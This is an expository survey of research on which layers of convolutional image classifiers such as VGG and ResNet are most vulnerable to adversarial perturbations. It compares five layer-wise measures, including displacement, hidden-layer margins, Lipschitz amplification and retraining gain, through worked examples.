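# Are Early or Late Layers of a Neural Network More Vulnerable to Adversarial Perturbation?

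## Convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations and the disputed question

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve photographs. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but adding noise that a person can barely see makes the network label it a wombat. Nearly all image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have this weakness. They process an image in a sequence of layers, and after more than a decade of work researchers still disagree about which layers cause the weakness.

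### What a convolutional network computes

The dispute mostly concerns convolutional networks, the standard type for image classification in the 2010s. The network's input is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how a layer processes its input. The layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across the input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter responds strongly wherever the input matches the pattern in its weights. Each filter's responses form a map. The layer then sets every negative response to zero. Some layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. This shrinks the map and makes the pattern's position less precise.

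The next layer takes this stack of maps as its input and applies its own filters in the same way. The numbers that layer $l$ outputs for a given image are the features at layer $l$. In the eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus examined, the first layer applies 96 filters to an image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers, counting the three colours). The top convolutional layer outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.

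After the convolutions come one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last of them is a linear classifier. For each class $k$ it holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, and from the final features $h$ it computes a class score

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k .$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights in all the layers together to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability.

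Zeiler and Fergus also projected each layer's features back into pixels to find out which patterns activate them. Layer 2 responds to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 is more class-specific, responding to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responds to whole objects in varied poses. An early, or shallow, layer is one near the image, with features such as edges and textures, and a late, or deep, layer is one near the output, where the response follows the object's class. When Zeiler and Fergus slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled a picture, the first-layer features changed dramatically and the top-layer features much less. This does not guarantee that late layers are also steadier under attack, because an attacker searches for the changes that late layers do respond to.

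Most of the evidence comes from two families of networks. One is VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* and built almost entirely from 3×3 filters. Two consecutive layers of these filters cover a 5×5 patch of their input, and three cover 7×7. Five max-pooling steps each halve the height and width of the feature maps, while the number of maps per layer grows from 64 to 512. The network ends with three fully connected layers. VGG versions have 11 to 19 weight layers, and studies of layer vulnerability mostly use VGG-11 or VGG-16.

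The other family is ResNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had found that simply stacking more layers could make a network worse: a plain network of 34 layers had an error of 28.54% where one of 18 layers had 27.94%. Their remedy was a shortcut around every few layers. A block with input $x$ outputs

$$y = F(x) + x ,$$

so its layers need only learn the difference $F$. With shortcuts the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%, and He and colleagues went on to 152 layers. A ResNet ends by averaging each map down to a single number and passing the result to one linear classifier. The shortcuts complicate any layer-by-layer study a little, since each block adds to what came before it instead of replacing it, and early and late features are less cleanly separate than in VGG.

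The usual image datasets are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually take them at 224 by 224 pixels. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) used both, along with Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that takes much less compute to train on.

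### How small is small

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. One set of examples shows assorted photographs, all of which a well-known ImageNet network labels "ostrich" after they are altered.

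Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the chosen label and defined the robustness of a classifier $\hat{k}$ at an image $x$ as the length of the smallest change that alters its answer at all:

$$\Delta(x;\hat{k}) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, this is the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes, $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$, and the best attack moves straight towards that boundary. For a deep network the boundary is curved, so the DeepFool method treats it as flat near the current point, takes the step that would cross this flat boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbations it found were tiny, averaging 2.3% of the length of the image vector for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network.

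Most later experiments instead fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. Two measures of the change's size are common. The L2 norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L-infinity norm by arguing that a classifier should ignore differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, because storing images with 8 bits per value discards them.

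Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why a tiny change to every pixel can have a large effect. Take a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 to each value can move such a unit's output by about 96 times its average weight magnitude.

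A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget, because different norms allow different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the conventional budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 128/255 in L2. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity budget does not allow.

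### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common yardstick. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with true class $y$, and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. For an L-infinity budget each step is

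$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves each value by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge, and the next step starts from there. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. A targeted version of PGD lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the true one.

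*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, which are typical settings for CIFAR-10. The attack can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and uses the other six to search along it. It reduces the accuracy of networks with no special defence to 0%.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is reassuring for attacks on a whole network through its own loss, but less so for experiments that attack the final output and then read off the answer at another layer. The difference matters for several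 of the disputed results.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per update on CIFAR-10, which takes several times as much computation as standard training.

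Adversarial training works, within limits. The ResNet that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with standard training. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Since the same network's accuracy varied with the attack, accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack.

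Adversarial training can produce a fairly robust network with the same design as a fragile one. To study which layers are more vulnerable, researchers can inspect the layers of both networks or swap layers between them.

### The disputed question

The disagreement goes back to the first paper. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the network as a composition of its layers,

$$\phi(x) = \phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots\phi_1(x))),$$

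and calculated for each layer an upper bound on how much it can stretch a difference between two inputs. In the ImageNet network they analysed, the bound was 2.75 for the first convolutional layer and between 7 and 11 for the other four, with 3 to 4 for the fully connected layers. Instability, they concluded, can appear as early as the first layer. Yet when they trained on adversarial examples made at different depths, those for the higher layers seemed the more useful. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues called the results on whether to perturb the input or the hidden layers "inconsistent". The bounds also hint at why blame is hard to assign. Multiplied together, the eight of them allow a stretch of nearly 800,000, and no single layer accounts for more than a factor of 11. These are ceilings, and a large ceiling does not show that any real perturbation comes near it.

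Since then the evidence has gathered around three findings.

- Late layers are the weak point, because they compress the features of each class and discard most of the image.
- Early layers decide whether a network is robust.
- Early layers keep low-level detail and still recognise the right class when the network as a whole has been fooled.

Part of the evidence for blaming late layers comes from measuring how much an attack changes each layer's response. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared heatmaps of where each layer of VGG-16 focuses, with and without an attack, and found that deeper layers generally deviated more. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) describes attacked images moving further from their correct class in deeper layers, even as the classes themselves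 move apart. Neither measurement establishes that compression is the cause, and compression cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random, untrained weights also have adversarial examples, at an L2 distance of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ for an image with $d$ values, and that one gradient step finds them. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. An untrained network has not learned to compress any class, so compression could at most make a trained network more vulnerable.

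The evidence that early layers are more vulnerable comes mainly from Siddiqui and Breuel, who adversarially retrained parts of networks and kept the rest fixed. They asked whether the vulnerability lies in feature extraction or in the decision boundaries drawn by late layers. If the late layers were at fault, researchers could compute early features once, store them, and study attacks and defences on the stored features with far less computation. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that this would not work. Newer studies using other methods also support the case for early layers. *DeepProv* (2025) reports the largest gains from repairs to early layers, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports the best protection from noise injected into convolutional layers near the input.

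Su and colleagues are the main source for the claim that an attacked image's class can still be recognised from early-layer features. They assigned attacked images to the nearest class average at an early layer and got about 40% accuracy. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a 20-layer ResNet. These results seem to conflict with those of Siddiqui and Breuel, who found that attacked and unaltered images already produce visibly different features after the first block of layers. Su and colleagues found the two kinds of image indistinguishable at that stage. But Siddiqui and Breuel measured the overall distribution of feature vectors, while Su and colleagues measured how the classes cluster. Much of the dispute similarly involves studies that measure different things.

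The disagreement is also partly about what counts as the source of the vulnerability. *Generalization ability and Vulnerabilities to adversarial perturbations* (2022) proposes that shallow layers map all images to very similar codes, and that deeper layers then magnify the slight differences between them. On that account, one could blame the early layers for encoding images so similarly, or the late layers for magnifying any differences they receive.

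The question here is about layers within a single network, whether that network is VGG-11 or a 152-layer ResNet. Whether networks with more layers are more fragile is a separate question, although "deep" is used in discussing both. "Early" refers to a layer's position in the network, not to a stage of training. The two are easy to confuse because some work involves both. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), for example, finds that shallow layers become robust in the first phase of training and lose that robustness as standard training continues.

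## Five ways a layer can be called vulnerable

A successful attack does not reveal which layer failed. To see why, cut a network after any layer $l$. Write $h_l(x)$ for the features at that layer and $g_l$ for all the layers that follow, so that the whole network is

$$f(x) = g_l(h_l(x)).$$

Suppose an attack turns the image $x$ into $x'$ and the network's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Then $g_l(h_l(x'))$ is "dog" for every $l$, because it equals $f(x')$. The remaining layers output "dog" whether they start from the altered features at the first layer, the altered features at the tenth, or the altered image itself ($l = 0$).

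Swapping a whole layer's features between two runs therefore gives the same result at every depth. If a researcher runs the network on the clean image and pastes in the attacked image's features at layer $l$, the network outputs "dog". Pasting clean features into the attacked run restores "cat". (In a ResNet, the swap must be made between blocks, so that no shortcut bypasses it.) Blaming the first layer whose features look like a dog's would require a rule for classifying features. The only such rule in the network is the remaining layers, which output "dog" from the attacked features at every depth.

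Swapping part of a layer is more informative than swapping all of it. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, replaced only some of the first layer's maps with their attacked versions. In a 20-layer ResNet, replacing three of the 16 maps could be enough to ruin the network's accuracy, while most other sets of three did little. This shows which maps within the first layer do the damage, but not whether the first layer contributes more to the failure than the tenth, since swapping all 16 maps would only reproduce the original failure.

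Comparing layers takes some further measurement, and researchers have used at least five.

### Displacement

Displacement is how far an attack on the image moves the features at a layer, relative to their size:

$$D_l(x) = \frac{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}.$$

*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* (Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani, 2022) uses this ratio to list a network's "most vulnerable layers". It lists a layer if the layer's displacement exceeds the average over all layers and sampled images by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

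*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies a similar ratio to classifiers of network traffic, and takes a high value to mean that the layer greatly amplifies perturbations. This does not follow, because displacement at layer $l$ depends on every layer up to $l$, so a layer that merely passes on a large displacement scores as high as the one that produced it. Displacement also ignores direction, and features can move a long way without affecting the output if the remaining layers do not respond to movement in that direction.

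### Failure of a classifier read from the layer

A second approach replaces the rest of the network with a simpler reader. The usual choice is the class-centre classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean features at layer $l$ are nearest:

$$\hat{c}_l(x) = \arg\min_c \|h_l(x) - \mu_{l,c}\|.$$

Here $\mu_{l,c}$ is the average of $h_l$ over the clean training images of class $c$. The layer's failure rate is the share of attacked images for which $\hat{c}_l(x')$ is not the true class. Su and colleagues computed this rate for each layer and recorded how often the class-centre classifier agreed with the network's own output.

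The failure rate needs to be compared with the same classifier's failure rate on clean images, which can be high at an early layer where the classes still overlap, and with chance, which is a 90% failure rate for ten equally common classes. It also depends on the attack's target. Su and colleagues targeted the network's final output, and an adaptive attack, designed against the class-centre classifier itself, could cause more failures.

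### The smallest hidden-layer perturbation

The attacker can also skip the image and change the features directly. The question is then how small a change at layer $l$ alters the answer:

$$m_l(x) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max g_l(h_l(x)+\delta) \neq \arg\max g_l(h_l(x)).$$

At $l = 0$ this is the robustness that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined for images. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) extended the idea to any hidden layer by treating its features as the input to the layers that follow. Computing $m_l$ exactly is intractable for a deep network. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, approximated it by treating the boundary as flat, as DeepFool does. They divided the gap between the scores of the two leading classes by the length of the gap's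 gradient with respect to the features:

$$m_l(x) \approx \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|\nabla_{h_l} z_i - \nabla_{h_l} z_j\|_2}.$$

Another version limits how far an attack can change a layer's features and counts how many answers stay correct. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on hidden features in this way in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They set each layer's limit in proportion to how far attacks on the image move its features on average, measured by the largest change to any one feature. This keeps the limits realistic, but a layer that moves a lot under attack gets a larger limit and may look fragile for that reason alone.

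It may also be impossible to produce a hidden-layer perturbation with a small change to the image. A low $m_l$ therefore shows that the later layers are sensitive to some change in their input, but not that an attacker who controls only pixels can cause that change.

Displacement and $m_l$ are linked in a way that is easy to overlook. When an attack on the image succeeds, the change it causes at layer $l$ is itself a hidden-layer perturbation that alters the answer. Its length therefore cannot be less than the minimum:

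$$\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\| \;\ge\; m_l(x).$$

If a layer's features lie far from the decision boundary, every successful attack has to move them far. A large displacement may therefore mean that the features are hard to push across the boundary, not that the layer is weak.

### Amplification and the chain of Lipschitz constants

Amplification isolates what a single layer does to a perturbation that reaches it. If $\phi_{l+1}$ is layer $l+1$ on its own, the amplification from $l$ to $l+1$ near the image $x$ is

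$$\Lambda_l(x) = \max_{u \text{ near } h_l(x)} \frac{\|\phi_{l+1}(u) - \phi_{l+1}(h_l(x))\|}{\|u - h_l(x)\|}.$$

This is a local Lipschitz constant. The ordinary Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between any two inputs.

In practice, researchers measure the stretch only for particular perturbations, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured the stretch that actual attacks cause and compared it with the stretch from harmless changes, such as cropping or flipping the image. The comparison is useful because some layers stretch almost every change.

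The constants of successive layers combine by multiplication:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(\phi_1)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\phi_2)\cdots\mathrm{Lip}(\phi_K).$$

This is why the per-layer bounds of Szegedy and colleagues multiply to such a large upper bound for the whole network. The network reaches that bound only if each layer outputs the perturbation in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Usually these directions don't fully align, so the perturbation grows less than the bound allows. Kumari and colleagues point out that robust layers can make a network robust but aren't necessary for it.

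The chain also connects the image to the hidden layers. If the layers up to $l$ stretch distances by at most $\mathrm{Lip}(h_l)$, then

$$m_0(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m_l(x)}{\mathrm{Lip}(h_l)}.$$

The guarantee for the image is weak if the early layers stretch a lot or if the later layers leave little room before the boundary. The value of $m_0$ alone doesn't distinguish these two causes.

Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, applied similar reasoning to perturbations that start inside the network. A change of length $\epsilon$ at layer $l$ moves the class scores by at most $K_l\,\epsilon$, where $K_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of the remaining layers. Li argued that $K_l$ is typically larger for early layers, because more layers follow, and so gave early layers smaller perturbation budgets during training. This assumes that later layers mostly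 stretch distances. If they mostly shrink them, $K_l$ can be smaller for an early layer than for a late one. In *APEX* (2026), random noise injected into ResNet-18 networks scattered the outputs more when it entered at a deeper layer. Li's bound concerns the worst perturbation, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that a perturbation need not have a larger effect when more layers follow.

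A layer's weights also don't reliably indicate its Lipschitz constant. Most modern convolutional networks, including the VGG networks that Siddiqui and Breuel tested, contain batch normalisation, which divides each feature by its spread across a batch of images. Where the spread is small, the division magnifies small differences. Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the constant of a whole network with such layers can grow exponentially with depth even when no weight matrix stretches its input. This worst-case result doesn't show that a typical trained network is that unstable, but it does show that modest weights don't prove a layer is stable.

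### Robustness gained by retraining

The fifth measure asks how much robustness the network gains when a trainer changes only some of its layers. Let $S$ be the layers to retrain and $A$ the network's accuracy under a fixed attack procedure. The gain is

$$R_S = A(\theta_S^{\text{new}}, \theta_{\text{rest}}) - A(\theta_S, \theta_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $\theta_S^{\text{new}}$ are the weights after adversarial training of $S$ with everything else frozen.

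Siddiqui and Breuel divided each network into six modules, cutting where the feature maps shrink. They took a network with standard training, reset the weights of all the modules before or after a chosen cut, and retrained those modules on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps for the training attack and 200 for the test attack, both within 8/255. For a ResNet-18 they also moved the cut one layer at a time and tried every combination of modules, to see whether a mix of early and late modules worked better than consecutive ones.

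They also ran the reverse experiment, retraining part of an adversarially trained network on clean images. Adversarial retraining shows whether changing certain layers is enough to make a network robust, and the reverse shows whether it is enough to remove that robustness.

The test attack targets the retrained network, so the attacker can respond to the repair. This makes $R_S$ harder to inflate than it would be if the test used old adversarial images. But $R_S$ measures where a repair is possible, which may not be where the fault lies. The gain also depends on the frozen layers, because new early layers have to produce features that the old late layers can use, and new late layers can use only the features that the old early layers provide.

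### A two-layer example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how far these measures can disagree. The input is a pair of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The first layer copies it and the second rescales it:

$$h_1 = (x_1, x_2), \qquad h_2 = (0.1\,x_1,\; 10\,x_2).$$

The score is the sum of the two entries of $h_2$. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. At $h_1$ the class means are $(1, 0.1)$ for A and $(-1, -0.1)$ for B, so at $h_2$ they are $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, -1)$. The input to attack is $x = (1, 0.1)$, the mean of class A. All lengths are L2 norms.

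In terms of the input, the score is $0.1x_1 + 10x_2$, which equals 1.1 here. The classes differ mainly in $x_1$, but the network decides almost entirely by $x_2$. The distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{1.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.11.$$

The features at $h_1$ have length 1.005, so this is a change of 11%. The attack that causes it subtracts about 0.001 from $x_1$ and 0.11 from $x_2$.

For an attacker who changes $h_2$ directly, the score has weights $(1, 1)$, so the distance to the boundary is $1.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.78$. The features at $h_2$ also have length 1.005, so the attacker must change them by 77% of their length. By this measure, $h_1$ is far more fragile.

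Displacement gives the opposite ranking. The second layer multiplies the change in $x_2$ by ten, so the same input attack moves $h_2$ by about 1.10, or 109% of its length, compared with 11% for $h_1$.

The class-centre classifier also makes $h_2$ look weaker. Just past the boundary, the features at $h_1$ are about $(0.999, -0.010)$. They lie 0.11 from the mean of class A and 2.00 from the mean of class B, so the classifier is still right by a wide margin. At $h_2$ the features are about $(0.100, -0.100)$, which is 1.10 from A and 0.92 from B, so the classifier is wrong. In this example, an attack aimed directly at the class-centre classifier would also need a larger input change at $h_1$ (about 1.0) than at $h_2$ (0.10).

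The step from $h_1$ to $h_2$ can amplify a change by up to 10 times, and the step from $h_2$ to the score by up to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Their product gives a ceiling of 14.1, but the true maximum amplification from input to score is 10.0. The ceiling therefore gives a valid but pessimistic guarantee that no input change below 0.078 alters the answer.

Retraining either layer alone improves robustness by the same amount, so the two layers tie on this measure. If the second layer stays fixed and the score's weights change from $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.01)$, the score becomes $x_1 + 0.1x_2$. The smallest successful input change rises from 0.11 to about 1.0, the best possible for these two class means. Changing the second layer to $(x_1, 0.1x_2)$ and keeping the original weights gives the same score. Either change works because the rescaling loses no information. In a real network, pooling and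 the removal of negative values can discard information that later layers cannot recover.

| Measure | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Weaker layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement under the smallest input attack | 11% | 109% | $h_2$ |
| Class-centre classifier just past the boundary | right | wrong | $h_2$ |
| Smallest direct change that alters the answer | 0.11 (11%) | 0.78 (77%) | $h_1$ |
| Largest amplification in the next step | 10 | 1.4 | $h_1$ |
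| Smallest input attack after retraining the next step | 1.0 | 1.0 | neither |

The amplification row depends on a convention. The factor of ten belongs to the step between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so one could equally attribute it to the layer that computes $h_2$.

The example also shows that a hidden-layer perturbation may have little to do with attacks on the input. The smallest successful change at $h_2$ subtracts 0.55 from both entries. To cause this change from the input, an attacker would have to subtract 5.5 from $x_1$, which is 50 times as large as the smallest input attack. The new weights $(10, 0.01)$ make the network nine times more robust at the input, but they reduce the length of the smallest successful change at $h_2$ from 0.78 to 0.10. A researcher who tested only $h_2$ would conclude that the new weights had made the network less robust.

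### Norms, scales and widths

Some differences between layers come from the arbitrary scale of their features. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a network that sets negative values to zero. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a constant greater than 1, and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant, leaves the network's answer for every image unchanged but increases all distances at the first of the two layers. An unnormalised $m_l$ can therefore be made arbitrarily large.

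Dividing by the length of the features, as displacement does, cancels this effect. Jiang and colleagues divided instead by the spread of the features over the training images, which is the square root of the summed variances of the individual features. The two choices can give quite different results. Suppose every image produces features of length about 10 at some layer, but the features of different images lie only about 1 apart. An attack that moves the features by 1 then moves them by only 10% of their length, but by as much as the typical difference between images. This matters for the idea that early layers give all images very similar codes, because dividing by length would make such layers look steady under attack, while dividing by spread might not.

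Neither method removes all the arbitrariness. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes normalising by variance as only a partial remedy, partly because layers also differ in their number of features. A single normalising number per layer also cannot undo a rescaling that differs from feature to feature. In the two-layer example, suppose the first entry of $h_2$ is multiplied by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the score weights become $(0.1, 10)$ to compensate. The network computes exactly the same score, but $h_2$ is now identical to $h_1$. Its displacement drops from 109% to 11%, and its class-centre classifier becomes correct. Such changes do not affect the network's robustness at the input, which is an advantage of measuring the retraining gain there.

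A layer's width also affects its measured amplification. The first layer of a VGG network turns a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values into 64 maps of 32 by 32, or 65,536 values. If the average squared change per value stays the same, the L2 length of the change still grows by a factor of 4.6 because there are more values. Yun and colleagues therefore divide the squared length by the number of features before comparing layers. Their measure shows no amplification in this example, although the plain L2 ratio is 4.6. The chain of Lipschitz constants uses the plain ratio, so Yun and colleagues put the widths back in when they relate their measure to that chain.

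The L-infinity norm does not grow in this way, but it makes wide layers look fragile in another, because many small changes add up, as in the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues. If such a unit gets four times as many inputs, while its output and the size of its weights stay the same, the smallest change that brings the output to zero halves in L2 and falls to a quarter in L-infinity. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains the general rule that the norm of the perturbation determines a matching norm for the gradient. For an L2 budget, this is the gradient's L2 norm, and for an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

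In the two-layer example, switching to the L-infinity norm leaves the smallest successful change at $h_1$ at about 0.11 but lowers the one at $h_2$ from 0.78 to 0.55. The gap narrows, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking might change in a network with thousands of features and a smaller initial gap between layers.

### The measures in the dispute

The argument that late layers are more vulnerable relies mostly on displacement. The compression argument adds a claim about $m_l$, that late features are close to the boundary relative to their size. But when Khalooei and colleagues measured displacement in a VGG-19 and a WideResNet, a ResNet with more maps per layer, the most displaced layer was one of the first two.

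People who argue that early layers decide robustness rely mainly on the retraining gain. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) supports them with a related test. It added noise to one hidden layer at a time and found less robustness the deeper that layer was. The claim that early layers still recognise the right class is based on the class-centre classifier. Either side can cite amplification, blaming early layers for starting a perturbation's growth or late layers for finishing it.

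The class-centre and retraining results can be reconciled because the attacks had different targets. Su and colleagues attacked the original network's output and found that early features still indicated the right class, which suggests that new late layers should be able to use those features. Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining late layers was not enough, but they attacked the retrained network, so the perturbation could disrupt whatever early information the new late layers had learned to use.

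There is some evidence from outside image classification that such measures also disagree in large networks. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied language models that fail when a question contains typos. For each layer, they measured how much the typos changed the features, how often restoring the clean features corrected the answer, and how much a small trainable add-on helped. The three measures peaked at different layers. In the two models where restoring features worked reliably enough to test, the layers whose features changed most tended to be those where restoration helped least, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. However, neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations, and typos are not adversarial perturbations, so the size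 of the disagreement may not carry over to convolutional networks under attack.

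## How features are compressed and classes separated from layer to layer

The argument that late layers are more vulnerable starts from how a trained network processes unattacked images. With each layer, the network's representations of images in the same class tend to become more alike, and the classes become easier to tell apart. Researchers broadly agree on this pattern, but they measure it in different ways and use "compression" to mean several things. As a result, some papers locate compression in late layers and others in early ones.

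### Two measures, worked out by hand

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, use one number for each half of the pattern. Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ training images each. Write $\mu_{l,k}$ for the mean features of class $k$ at layer $l$, and $\bar\mu_l$ for the mean over all images. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W^l$ describes how images scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B^l$ describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean. The traces of these matrices are average squared distances:

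$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W^l = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i}\|h_l(x_{k,i})-\mu_{l,k}\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B^l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|\mu_{l,k}-\bar\mu_l\|^2 .$$

Within-class compression is the fall of their ratio from layer to layer, and between-class discrimination is the growth of the smallest angle between class means:

$$C_l = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_W^l}{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_B^l}, \qquad D_l = 1-\max_{k\neq k'}\frac{\langle\mu_{l,k},\mu_{l,k'}\rangle}{\|\mu_{l,k}\|\,\|\mu_{l,k'}\|}.$$

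This $D_l$ is different from the displacement $D_l(x)$ in the previous section. $D_l$ is 0 when two class means point in the same direction, and 1 when the closest pair is at right angles. If a layer outputs no negative values, no two means can be more than 90 degrees apart, so $D_l$ cannot exceed 1.

Take two classes with two images each, and a linear layer that maps $(x, y)$ to $(0.75x-0.25y,\; -0.25x+0.75y)$. This layer halves the sum $x+y$ and leaves the difference $x-y$ alone. Applying it twice gives:

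| Features | Class A | Class B | $C_l$ | $D_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (5, 3), (3, 1) | (3, 5), (1, 3) | 1 | 0.20 |
| After layer 1 | (3, 1), (2, 0) | (1, 3), (0, 2) | 1/4 | 0.62 |
| After layer 2 | (2, 0), (1.5, −0.5) | (0, 2), (−0.5, 1.5) | 1/16 | 1.28 |

At the input, the class means are (4, 2) and (2, 4). Each image differs from its class mean by 1 in both coordinates, a squared distance of 2. Each class mean is also at a squared distance of 2 from the overall mean (3, 3), so $C_0 = 2/2 = 1$. The cosine between the class means is $16/20 = 0.8$, which gives $D_0 = 0.2$.

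Each layer divides $C_l$ by four, because the images of a class differ only in the sum $x+y$, which the layer halves. $D_l$ rises because the angle between the class means grows, while the distance between them stays at 2.83 in every row. The angle is small at first because both means contain a large shared part, (3, 3), and it grows as that part shrinks.

### The theorem for deep linear networks

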